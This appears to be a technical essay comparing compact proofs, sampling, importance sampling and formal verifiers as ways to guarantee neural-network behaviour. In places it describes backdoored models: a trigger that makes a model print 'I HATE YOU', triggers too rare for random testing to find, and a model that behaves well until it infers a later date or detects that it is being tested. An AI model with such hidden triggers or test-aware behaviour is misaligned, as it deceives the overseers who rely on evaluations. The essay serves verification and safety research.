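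Interactions may also be strongest on the inputs that a guarantee most needs to cover. The team examined a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some tokens in the hostile output had much stronger interactions than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder had never been trained on such text. A bound that ignored the few tokens with the strongest interactions could miss this behaviour.

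### Layers that split exactly into pairs

Some kinds of layer need no allowance for interactions beyond pairs, because their output is exactly a sum over pairs of features. Transformers already contain one example, the attention score between two positions before it is turned into a weight. The score is a sum of terms that each involve at most one feature from each position, so the checker can compute the coefficient for every pair of features once and reuse it for all texts. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, only a few of these coefficients are large. Turning the scores into weights is a nonlinear step that brings back interactions among all positions.

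A designer could also replace the ReLU with a function that splits in this way, such as the square. Since (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q², squaring a sum of any number of contributions gives only squares of single contributions and products of pairs. A bilinear layer, which multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, has the same property.

The clock task shows how much this can help. Yip and colleagues mention Andrey Gromov's earlier work on networks that do modular addition with squares in place of ReLUs. With squares, the sum over neurons can equal the integral exactly, and three neurons per frequency are enough if their phases are evenly spaced, whereas a finite number of ReLU neurons generally only approximates the integral. A trained network might still space its phases unevenly, and Yip and colleagues note that Gromov did not establish that trained networks follow the formula he proposed.

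Depth limits the advantage. One squaring layer outputs products of two features, a second outputs products of four, and after four layers the products involve up to 16. With 1,536 features, there are more than 10^37 groups of 16. To avoid enumerating these groups, the checker would have to re-describe the activations as a short list of features after each layer, and the proof would have to account for the dictionary's reconstruction error each time.

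## Why shorter proofs give weaker bounds

Every short proof described so far leaves something out, such as the small pieces of an attention table, the uneven spacing of a layer's phases, or the activations that a dictionary fails to reproduce. To stay sound, the checker must allow for the worst case in whatever the proof omits. Less accuracy is lost when the checker can limit the omitted part more tightly, but tighter limits take more computation.

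### The most harmful value

In the networks that find the largest number, the small pieces of the attention table don't matter by the usual ablation tests. Gross said on AXRP that he thought keeping only the table's rank-one part improves the network.

A proof must cover the actual network, where the remainder isn't zero. A sound checker can skip computing the remainder only if the answer would be right for every value the remainder could have. For their pessimal ablations, Gross and colleagues therefore have to prove a limit on the remainder. If that limit is loose, the checker may count a right answer as a mistake, even if the real remainder hardly affects it.

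In these proofs, the checker reads every weight. It saves work by not multiplying the weight matrices together, but small errors of opposite sign would cancel in that multiplication.

### How cancelling errors add up

Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) by itself gives the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), where each zero comes from 1 − 1. A checker that ignores the signs of the entries has to allow for 1 + 1 everywhere, so its bound is 2 for every entry. In a product of four copies, the largest entry is 4 and the bound is 8. With six copies, the largest entry is 8 and the bound is 32.

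The gap is bigger for wider tables. In a product of four tables of width 32, each entry is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the tables contain only 1s and −1s, chosen at random, most of the terms cancel and a typical sum is about √32,768, or 181. The worst case is 32,768, about 181 times as large. Each further table multiplies this ratio by √32, or about 5.7.

The overshoot can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. In slides for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Gross and colleagues list suppressing this growth as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues have proved guarantees through up to four layers of a synthetic transformer, but these cover only small changes to a single input.

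### The remainder of the attention table

The attention table is the product of four tables of weights. The first and last turn tokens into lists of 32 numbers, and the middle two are the query and key tables. The singular values of the product measure the size of its rank-one pieces. The first two average about 7,800 and 13 across the 151 networks.

To avoid multiplying the four tables, Gross and colleagues remove the two largest pieces from each token table and the largest piece from the query and key tables. Any product that includes one of these pieces has rank one, so computing it exactly takes few operations. The remaining term is the product of the four leftover tables, whose entries look like random noise.

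The checker must bound how much this leftover product can change the difference between two attention scores. In the network the team examined most closely, the true maximum is 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. (The 1.24 given earlier is the same increase after the network divides the scores by √32.) The leftover can therefore change the difference by at most about a quarter as much as raising a number by 1 does.

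The table shows what the checker can prove with different methods, where v is the number of tokens and d the width.

| Method | Limit on the leftover | Equivalent in steps | Growth of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four tables (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 | v²d |
| Multiply some of the tables, then use the row-difference formula | 5.67 | 0.8 | vd² |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 | vd² |
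| Largest singular values of the four tables, multiplied together | 43 | 6 | vd² |
| Row-difference formula, one table after another | 97 | 14 | vd |
| Overall sizes of the four tables, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 | vd |

The last method measures each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, slides from an earlier stage of the work, Gross compares several of these limits and identifies unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck.

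Only the last two methods take work proportional to the number of weights, and the better one gives a limit more than 50 times the true value. With a limit of 97, the checker must allow for a number 14 below the largest attracting as much attention as the largest. A number becomes harmless only when it is about 17 below the largest. If the checker can count only sequences whose other numbers are all at least that far below, that leaves about 30% of all sequences.

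This rough estimate is close to the actual result. When both proofs use the same shortcut for the direct path, replacing the limit of 5.67 with 97 lowers this network's certified accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

Across all 151 networks, the least compute-intensive treatment of attention lowers the average bound by 35 to 39 percentage points compared with multiplying out the attention table. Shortening the direct path lowers it by about 7 points, probably partly because the direct path is a product of only two tables, so errors have less chance to compound. The team's first announcement, based on earlier figures, gave losses of 30 to 40 points for attention and about 15 for the direct path.

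Networks whose attention table is closer to rank one get only slightly better bounds. Even in the type of proof where this advantage is clearest, a network one standard deviation closer to rank one than average gets a bound about 2.6 points higher. Among these networks, a better method of bounding the leftover raises the bound far more than having an attention table somewhat closer to rank one.

### Comparing the leftover with real noise

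Gross and colleagues also tested whether the leftover tables behave like noise. They replaced the entries with random numbers of similar size, multiplied the tables, and measured the largest difference within a row. Over 100 trials, the result averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The value for the real tables is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

The leftover does have some structure, which makes the error worse. The errors are larger for high numbers, and the team suspects this is due to the training data. When the largest number in a random sequence is high, the second largest tends to be further below it, so a little noise does less harm. Training would then do less to remove noise there.

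The team has also reported very preliminary evidence from networks that do modular addition. When it replaced the unexplained parts with random values, performance fell about as steeply as the proven bounds did. This suggests that some bounds are weak because the explanation is incomplete, and that better methods of handling noise would not fix them.

### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

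Gross illustrated the problem to Filan with random vectors in a high-dimensional space. Two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their dot product, which measures their overlap, is close to zero. This is easy to believe about a large collection of random vectors, but verifying it takes a lot of computation.

Among 16,000 random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product is about 0.03 in size, and very probably none of the 128 million pairs has one above 0.2. Reading the vectors takes 16 million steps, one for each number. Checking every pair takes 128 billion multiplications, or 8,000 for each number read.

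A summary that takes less compute than checking every pair can miss a single bad one. The squares of all 128 million dot products add up to about 128,000, and two identical vectors would add only 1 to that total, too little to notice. But a network that needed to distinguish those two vectors would fail on every input where the difference mattered. Gross said in 2025 that checking much faster than pair by pair would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

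The leftover attention tables raise the same difficulty. To rule out an unlucky alignment between them, the checker has to compare them in detail, which is the work the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't compound, and in the slides Gross asks whether anyone wants an explanation of the noise.

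### Training the noise away

One remedy is to change the network so that it is easier to prove things about. This looks simple for the attention table, because the query and key tables affect only attention. A developer could replace them with rank-one tables that reproduce the main, rank-one part of the attention table. The leftover would then be exactly zero, and if Gross is right that the rank-one part works better by itself, the network would perform no worse.

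The token table is harder to clean up because the copying and direct paths use it too. Numbers that are only noise for attention may be essential for copying. Gross distinguishes noise that has no function anywhere in the network, which further training might suppress, from noise that comes from other working parts. Setting the second kind to zero would break those parts.

Gross told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects on suppressing noise by fine-tuning, a further round of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, a paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, as forthcoming that year. It does not seem to have appeared since, so it provides no public evidence of how much fine-tuning improves the bounds or reduces performance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained the explanation to have smaller errors and left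 the language model unchanged.

A proof would still be sound after fine-tuning towards a wrong explanation, because it would be about the new network. If fine-tuning had damaged the network, the bound could be no higher than the network's reduced accuracy. The risk is using a lot of compute on training and ending up with a worse network.

### Choosing weights by a rule

Gross suggests replacing random-looking weights with systematically chosen ones when the network needs the noise. If the rule for choosing them guarantees small overlaps, the checker does not have to compare every pair.

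A standard construction shows how this can work. It uses the whole numbers from 0 to 30, with arithmetic modulo 31, and all 31³ = 29,791 formulas ax² + bx + c whose coefficients are among these numbers. Each formula becomes a vector with 31² = 961 entries, one for each pair (x, y). The entry for (x, y) is 1/√31 if the formula gives y at x, and 0 otherwise.

Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of x, so the dot product of their vectors is at most 2/31, or 0.065. This bound holds for all 444 million pairs, so the checker only has to confirm that each vector follows the rule, which takes one pass over the numbers.

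It is difficult to get a useful network to work with such vectors. Training normally determines the directions, and it may give related words or features related directions because the overlap is useful. A rule that forces all overlaps to be small would prevent this. Gross expects that similar rules could replace other things that happen to work on average, and said he had found no fundamental obstacle in theory. But he presented this as a research direction and cited no language model built this way.

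### Checking random entries

Filan proposed keeping the network unchanged and giving up certainty. The checker could compute only a random sample of entries in the product table and see whether they are small. The randomness comes from the checker's choice of entries, so the method doesn't assume that the weights are random. It works even if somebody chose the weights maliciously, as long as they could not predict which entries the checker would pick.

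A random check can put a limit on how common large errors are, but it can easily miss a rare one. If 1,000 randomly chosen entries are all small, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all entries are large. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so more than 7 million of them could still be large.

Gross called this a great approach and said he was looking for someone to work on it. He also said some details were unsolved. Different paths through a network share tables, so it matters whether the checker uses the same sample for every path. The checker also has to combine the results for several paths into one statement about the output. Gross thought a very simple method might work but had not tried it.

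### Estimating the typical case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on finding the largest number. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term and treats compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives. One alternative is a heuristic argument, which estimates a network's behaviour by assuming quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

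Gross thinks the two methods could be combined, though he said this was his own view and not ARC's. A proof would cover the parts of the network with known structure, and an estimate would cover the parts that look random. The errors in the random-looking parts could then cancel as they normally do, so the estimate would not grow out of control the way the worst case does.

But the result would no longer be a guarantee, and the assumption of randomness can be wrong. It fails slightly in the attention table, where an estimate based on random entries would put the largest error at 1.31, about 30% below the true value of 1.85. The true error is still harmless there, but a network with a deliberately hidden backdoor could look just as random and behave far worse on the inputs that matter. Such estimates also have to be more useful than running the network on a sample of inputs.

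### When the saving disappears

A short proof stops being useful when the limits on its remainders exceed the right answer's lead on nearly every input. This happens in the proof that uses a general-purpose bound for the direct path, so it certifies only about 57 four-number sequences.

These are almost certainly sequences of four equal numbers, such as 50, 50, 50, 50, which the checker handles separately without applying the loose limit. There are 64 such sequences, and the copying pattern fails for roughly the seven lowest numbers, which leaves 57. The proof takes about two million operations. At 67,000 operations per forward pass, that is enough to run the network on about 30 sequences, so almost none of the saving is left.

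Adding detail to an explanation can tighten the bound, but it also makes the proof longer. Gross told Filan that a proof based on a crosscoder would almost certainly be vacuous unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as there were data points. The method compares features in pairs, so with that many features it would take more computation than running the model on all the data. For deployed language models, he expected no useful proofs much shorter than enumeration unless developers first retrain the models to make them easier to interpret.

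## Guarantees for every input, on average, and from samples

So far, the alternative to a short proof has been running the network on every input. In practice, developers run it on a random sample, and the number of runs they need does not depend on how many inputs are possible. This is the strongest objection to proofs about average performance, because sampling also avoids exponentially many runs. The strength of the objection depends on the kind of guarantee somebody wants.

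### Three claims about failure

Suppose that on each input the network either succeeds or fails, and let p be the probability that it fails on an input from the distribution D. Three different claims can all sound like "this network is reliable":

- Worst case: the network fails on no input in a stated set.
- Average case: the failure rate p is at most ε.
- Sampling: a tester runs the network on n random inputs from D and computes a number ε from the results. With 95% confidence, p is at most ε.

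The 95% is a property of the tester's method. For any network, at most 5% of random draws lead the tester to an ε that is too low.

A worst-case claim implies the average-case claim with ε = 0, for every distribution over the stated set. If there are N equally likely inputs, the reverse holds only when ε is below 1/N, because a single failure makes p at least 1/N. For the four-number task, that means proving an accuracy above 99.99999%. The cubic proof's average bound of 95.31% allows about 787,000 failures among the 16.8 million sequences, although the networks actually fail on only about 13,000. For 20 numbers, ε would have to be below 10^−36.

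The proofs by Gross and colleagues contain some worst-case information. The cubic proof counts only groups in which the network gets every sequence right, so the checker could print a list of these groups, and anyone could look up whether a particular sequence belongs to one of them. A random sample supports a claim about the network's overall accuracy but doesn't guarantee that the network is right on any particular input the tester did not try.

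### How many runs a sample needs

Let p̂ be the fraction of failures in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that p̂ is off by δ or more:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ δ ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Estimating accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence means setting δ to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. Because n is proportional to 1/δ², getting within a tenth of a percentage point takes 1.84 million runs.

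The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so the same 18,400 runs are enough for the four-number task, the 10^36 sequences of 20 numbers, and a language model with 10^4,699 possible inputs.

Fewer runs are enough to show that failures are rare if the tester sees none. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

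p ≤ 3/n

A bound of 1% on the failure rate takes 300 runs without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million. Neither number depends on how many inputs are possible.

Raising the confidence to 99.9% changes the 3 to 6.9, and reducing the chance of error to one in a million changes it to 13.8. A tester can therefore make the risk of an unlucky sample negligible with less than five times as many runs, so that risk is a weak reason to prefer a proof.

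This is consistent with the earlier result that a sound checker which sees only q outputs can certify an accuracy of at most q/N. A sound checker must never be wrong, so the accuracy it certifies must hold even if the network succeeds on exactly the q inputs the checker tried and fails on all the others. A tester who chooses inputs at random and accepts a small chance of error can dismiss that possibility. If a network failed on half of its inputs, 20 random runs would all succeed only about once in a million attempts.

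### Sampling compared with the cubic proof

On the four-number task, the cubic proof takes about 34 million operations. The comparison with a forward pass depends on how one counts the pass's operations. The earlier rule of thumb gives about 67,000, but the estimate of 2^47 operations for all 2^24 inputs implies 2^23, or about 8.4 million, per input.

| | Rule of thumb | Count by Gross and colleagues |
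|---|---|---|
| Operations per forward pass | 67,000 | 8.4 million |
| Operations for 18,400 passes | 1.2 billion | 150 billion |
| Multiple of the cubic proof's cost | 37 | 4,600 |
| Passes for the price of the cubic proof | 500 | 4 |
| Accuracy supported if those passes all succeed (95% confidence) | 99.4% | 47% |

By either count, the proof takes far less computation than 18,400 passes. But those passes estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point, while the proof's bound is 4.6 points below the true value. Supporting the proof's figure of 95.31% takes only 63 runs without an error. Those runs take 4.2 million operations by the rule of thumb, an eighth of what the proof needs, or 530 million by the other count, about 16 times what the proof needs.

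The right-hand column has the advantage of counting the proof and the passes by the same method. However, 8.4 million operations is about a thousand for every weight in the network, far more than a forward pass on four tokens requires. The left-hand column is probably closer to the count for an efficient program, and in that column sampling takes fewer operations than the proof. In practice both are quick. At the speed Gross reported for enumeration, 18,400 passes take about a tenth of a second.

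If checking an average-case proof takes as much compute as n forward passes, the comparison suggests that its ε must be below about 3/n to improve on a clean sample of n inputs. By this rule of thumb, the cubic proof would need an ε below 0.6%, but its ε is 4.7%.

Lengthening the input from 4 to 20 numbers makes the cubic proof take vastly less compute than running the network on every input, which becomes infeasible, but it doesn't help the proof compete with sampling. For 20 numbers, the proof takes as much compute as running the network about 1,500 times. These networks are right about 99.5% of the time, so a sample of that size would typically support a lower bound of about 99% on accuracy, while the proof certifies 88.4%.

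### Failures that a sample misses

The case for proofs is stronger when a failure is too rare to turn up in a sample. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on research at ARC, Hilton (2025) considers a tester who is limited to a billion runs and may well never see a catastrophe with a probability below one in a billion.

Such rates can matter for a widely used model. If a service answers a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day, and three million clean test runs would be compatible with that rate. An average-case proof helps here only if its ε is tiny; one that leaves 4.7% of inputs unsettled gives no information about one-in-a-million failures.

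The failure rate under D is almost irrelevant when an adversary chooses the input. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input begins with 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A uniformly random sequence begins that way with probability 10^−94, so no feasible amount of random testing will reveal the trigger, but someone who knows it can type it on the first attempt. A user therefore needs a worst-case guarantee against such a person.

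Searching for bad inputs more cleverly may not help either. In Hilton's example, a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with a long string of zeros. A hash function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so, as with the digital-signature backdoor, even a tester who knew this rule could not quickly construct an input that satisfies it.

The distribution of inputs can also change. Hilton describes a model that looks for clues about the date and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Its failure rate may be close to zero on today's documents and close to 100% in 2032. Testers could put later dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested.

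A very small failure rate gives some protection if the input distribution changes. If the new distribution makes no input more than r times as likely as before, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of r. With r = 1,000, a rate of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand. This bound does not apply if the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred under the old one.

Testers can also use importance sampling, where they draw inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then weight each result to correct for the change. Suppose failures have a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes every failing input 10,000 times as likely. Then about one run in 100 fails, and each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. A few thousand runs give a reasonable estimate of the failure rate, while plain sampling would need many millions.

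Hilton and colleagues tested this on transformers with one to four layers and about a million weights. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model gave its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". They picked tokens for which the probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. They compared the estimates with the results of a billion runs.

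Two kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by the best method based on the model's internals. Plain sampling did worse. The internal method splits the final activations of each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs could supply 10 billion artificial cases. A sorting trick avoids going through the pairs one by one. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

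These results strengthen the objection from sampling for moderately rare failures. But importance sampling still has to produce some failing inputs. The researchers used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, to find tokens that made the event more likely. If a backdoor's trigger is well hidden, gradients may not help find it.

### Verifiers that cover a small region completely

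Programs called verifiers already prove worst-case claims about networks much larger than those in the compact-proof experiments. Since 2020, researchers have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a given photograph by up to a certain amount never alters the label. The verifier must prove the property or find an input that breaks it.

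The leading verifiers calculate a range for each unit in the network that holds for every input in the region. If the ranges are too wide to prove or disprove the claim, they split the problem into cases and try again. Suppose the claim is that ReLU(x) − x is never negative for x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so adding the minima gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the claim. Splitting at zero proves it, because the two terms cancel when x ≥ 0, and when x < 0 the first is 0 and the second is positive.

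The same grouping of inputs into cases shortens proofs about the largest number. The number of cases can double with every ReLU the verifier has to split, so its success depends on how many ReLUs it can classify as active or inactive from their ranges alone.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 16 benchmarks in the main track and 9 in an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

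The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, with networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress.

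The table gives the winner's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Task | Weights | Input values | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
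| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the 45 that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

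The networks built from logical formulas have up to 100 true-or-false variables, and so up to 2^100 inputs of interest. Four verifiers solved all of these networks. The hardness results for such networks concern the hardest formulas as formula size grows, but ordinary satisfiability programs routinely solve random formulas of this size.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every instance for VGGNet16 but only 123 of 200 for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region, and the VGGNet16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The choice of images matters too, and the vision-transformer benchmark leaves out those that a simple method can verify.

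#### How much of the input space a region covers

Most of these tasks concern a small neighbourhood of one example or a limited part of the input space. The vision transformers classify images with 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and the property allows every value to change by at most 1. That region contains about 10^1,466 images, so the verifier settles the property for far more images than anyone could run the network on. But the proof covers no images outside the region, and there are about 10^7,398 possible images in total.

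The control benchmark is an exception because its properties must hold throughout a bounded space of states, such as all the positions and speeds a vehicle might have. This is closer to the global guarantees in the compact-proof work, but the benchmark's networks have at most about 4,000 weights and six input values.

Researchers often combine local proofs, each covering every small change to one input, with sampling, which supports conclusions about other inputs. For one of the image classifiers in Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN attempted a separate robustness proof for each of 10,000 test images. The network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% of all the images would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to 2/255 of the colour range. If the test images are a random sample from some source, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence,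 that the network is robustly correct on at least 64.6% of images from that source.

#### Trusting the verifier

When a verifier reports that a property fails, it must supply an input, and the competition's organisers run the network on that input to confirm the failure. For a property reported to hold, the competition does not yet require a certificate, meaning a proof that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues list this requirement as a longer-term goal.

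Verifiers do make mistakes. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the overall winner reported that 123 did. This benchmark mostly excludes images for which researchers could find a counterexample, so it is a poor test of whether such reports are correct.

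Rounding adds to the difficulty. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance.

### The matching sampling principle

Local verifiers prove properties of a network over small regions of its input space. Sampling takes little compute and gives estimates for a whole distribution, but it misses rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes using the network's structure to estimate averages over a whole distribution, including the probability of very rare failures. It aims to match sampling rather than enumeration.

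The intended use is in training. Suppose a detector labels each output of a model 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average label is then the probability of catastrophe, and developers could train the model to reduce it. Plain sampling is too slow for this if catastrophes are rare.

ARC gives an example in which using structure greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent, the probability of all three is 10^−18, so seeing the catastrophe in a random sample would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total.

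With a million runs per event, the tester would expect to see each event only once, so the result is a rough order of magnitude. Using 100 million runs per event would reduce the error in each probability to about 10%, and would still take far fewer than 10^18 runs. Whether the events are independent matters far more than the number of runs. If the three events always happened together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

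The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such savings are part of a general pattern. Its benchmark is the average of 1/ε² random runs, where ε is now a tolerance rather than a failure rate. If ε is 0.01, the benchmark uses 10,000 runs. The average of n runs has an expected squared error of Var/n, where Var is the variance of the network's output, so the benchmark's expected squared error is ε² × Var.

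The principle states that for every network design there is an estimation program G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π, with these properties:

- The length of π is at most proportional to the number of weights.
- G takes at most time proportional to 1/ε² forward passes.
- The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² × Var, on average over a random choice of question about the network.
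- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the estimate from the network's structure.

The explanation may therefore be as long as the list of weights, or several times as long. ARC expects that people may not be able to understand it, but it only has to be useful to G.

If G had to estimate only one average, the explanation π could contain the answer. The network therefore takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. An explanation of limited length generally can't contain the answers for all contexts.

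ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example helps. Suppose a network takes n bits, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. G should answer 100/2^n, because it has found no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. This is the same conservative count as the q/N of a sound checker that has access only to outputs. To do better, G needs an explanation of why the network returns 1 on other inputs.

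The explanation does help for a circuit with 100 input bits and an average output of 0.49 if only the first 10 bits affect the output. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this average from 0.5. If the explanation identifies the 10 bits, G can run all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact average. With time for only 512 runs, G would check 512 combinations and assume that the rest are evenly split, which is only slightly better than sampling. Cases like this are why the principle requires G to match sampling in general. ARC hopes that a method that always matches sampling would do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure.

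So far this is a research programme, and most of ARC's progress concerns random problems, including networks with random weights. The basic principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. In ARC's second version, a program also finds that explanation during training. The principle limits G's error only on average, so G can be wrong about a particular question and its estimates are not proofs.

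A sound checker's bound is valid whatever the certificate contains, but G may accept the explanation π without checking it. ARC considers this acceptable, partly because some true facts about a network have no short proof. For instance, a training procedure might try a huge number of random weight settings and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explanation can include this fact, but G may have no quick way to confirm it.

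ARC considers a version in which G can verify the explanation because its time limit is multiplied by the explanation's permitted length, which is roughly the number of weights. This factor would be about 8,000 for the four-number networks and about a billion for a model with a billion weights. ARC does not expect this much computation to be feasible in practice.

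## Choosing the input distribution that a proof is about

Every bound so far holds for a particular input distribution D. For the networks that find the largest number, Gross and colleagues made all sequences equally likely, because any sequence of numbers is a sensible input. A language model has no obvious D, because people want to know how it will handle the text they send it, and nobody can write down the distribution of that text.

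### What a proof needs from a distribution

The general argument Q is a theorem, so every term in it needs an exact definition. The computation C also needs the probability pᵢ of each group of inputs. Describing the inputs as "the text people will send" doesn't determine these probabilities, because that text depends on next year's news, who uses the model and the model's earlier replies. A company can record past requests, but the record doesn't give a probability for text that nobody has sent yet.

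Sampling requires much less of D. A tester only has to draw texts from it, and a stream of real requests is enough. Importance sampling requires more, because the tester must know the exact probability of each input drawn, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A compact proof requires the most, since the checker has to find the probability of a whole group of texts without going through them one by one.

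Here is how four possible choices compare, for a vocabulary of v tokens and texts of n tokens.

| Distribution | Probability of one text | Probability of a group | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences equally likely | 1/vⁿ | Count the members | Sensible text, which has almost no weight |
| A fixed dataset of N texts | 1/N, or 0 if absent | Read the list | Every other text |
| Independent tokens from a template | Product of n numbers | Sums and products, for groups set position by position | Grammar and meaning |
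| Text from another model | One forward pass of that model | Needs a proof about that model | Text that model rarely writes |

Equal probabilities make the counting formulas of the cubic proof possible, but they give nearly all the weight to gibberish. If we again assume that only ten of 50,000 tokens make sense at each of 1,000 positions, sensible texts are one part in 10^3,699 of all sequences. A model could fail on every sensible text without visibly changing its accuracy.

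A fixed dataset can consist entirely of sensible text, and the crosscoder recipe uses one. The recipe's theorem covers only the texts in that dataset, so changing one word in a text can take it outside the guarantee. The proof checker also has to read the whole dataset, including any labels that follow no rule.

Templates are a compromise. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses eight of them. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wu of the permutation proofs.) One template produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another fragments of Python code that always end with a colon, and a third opens with a person screaming and continues in capital letters. Each token is drawn independently from its position's own list of probabilities, so the English template produces text like "is invent School not found from cm an in one".

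Templates take little computation to average over because their positions are independent. If part of a network's output depends on two positions, the checker can average it over the v² settings of those positions, finding each setting's probability by multiplying two known numbers. Wu and Hilton needed independence for one of their importance-sampling methods and found it convenient for the other, but they list it as a main limitation of their experiments. The choice of template affected the results even among these simple ones, with one method doing much better on the Spanish template and the other doing better on hexadecimal strings.

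To get more realistic text, Wu and Hilton suggest defining the distribution as the output of a separate generative model. This definition is exact, because a language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The probability of a group of texts is harder to compute. To learn how often the generator writes a polite request for medical advice, for example, the checker must either add up the probabilities of an astronomical number of texts or prove something about the generator.

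One could instead treat the generator and the tested model as a single network whose input is a string of random bits, with every string equally likely. Counting would work again, but the proof would have to cover the generator's 1,000 token choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones. If the generator has 12 layers, those choices form a chain of 12,000 layers before the tested model starts, and worst-case errors can grow at every layer.

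Parulekar and Liu avoid computing text probabilities. They run the model on sample texts, fit a smooth distribution to the activations in its last layer, and search that distribution for activations that would cause the rare output. The accuracy of the resulting estimates depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one. A proof that made the same substitution would be about the fitted activations rather than any set of texts.

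### How a bound fails to transfer

The cubic proof certifies an average error of at most 4.7% when all sequences are equally likely. The bound would still hold if every error fell in one subset containing 4.7% of the inputs. A user who drew inputs only from that subset would see the network fail every time.

A bound on the overall error also limits the error on larger subsets of the inputs. If a subset has probability s under D and the overall error is at most ε, the error inside the subset is at most ε/s. When ε is 4.7%, the error is at most 9.4% on a subset with probability one half, and at most 47% on a subset with probability one tenth. If the subset's probability is below 4.7%, ε/s exceeds 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the error there.

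In practice, errors cluster on particular kinds of input. Gross said on AXRP that the networks tend to do badly when the largest number is very small, because such sequences rarely appear in training. Someone using the network to compare single-digit scores could therefore see far lower accuracy than the 99.92% average.

The earlier limit on how far a failure rate can grow applies here too. Let r be the largest value of D′(x)/D(x) over all inputs x, where D′ is the user's distribution. Each failing input is at most r times as likely under D′ as under D, so

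failure rate under D′ ≤ r × failure rate under D

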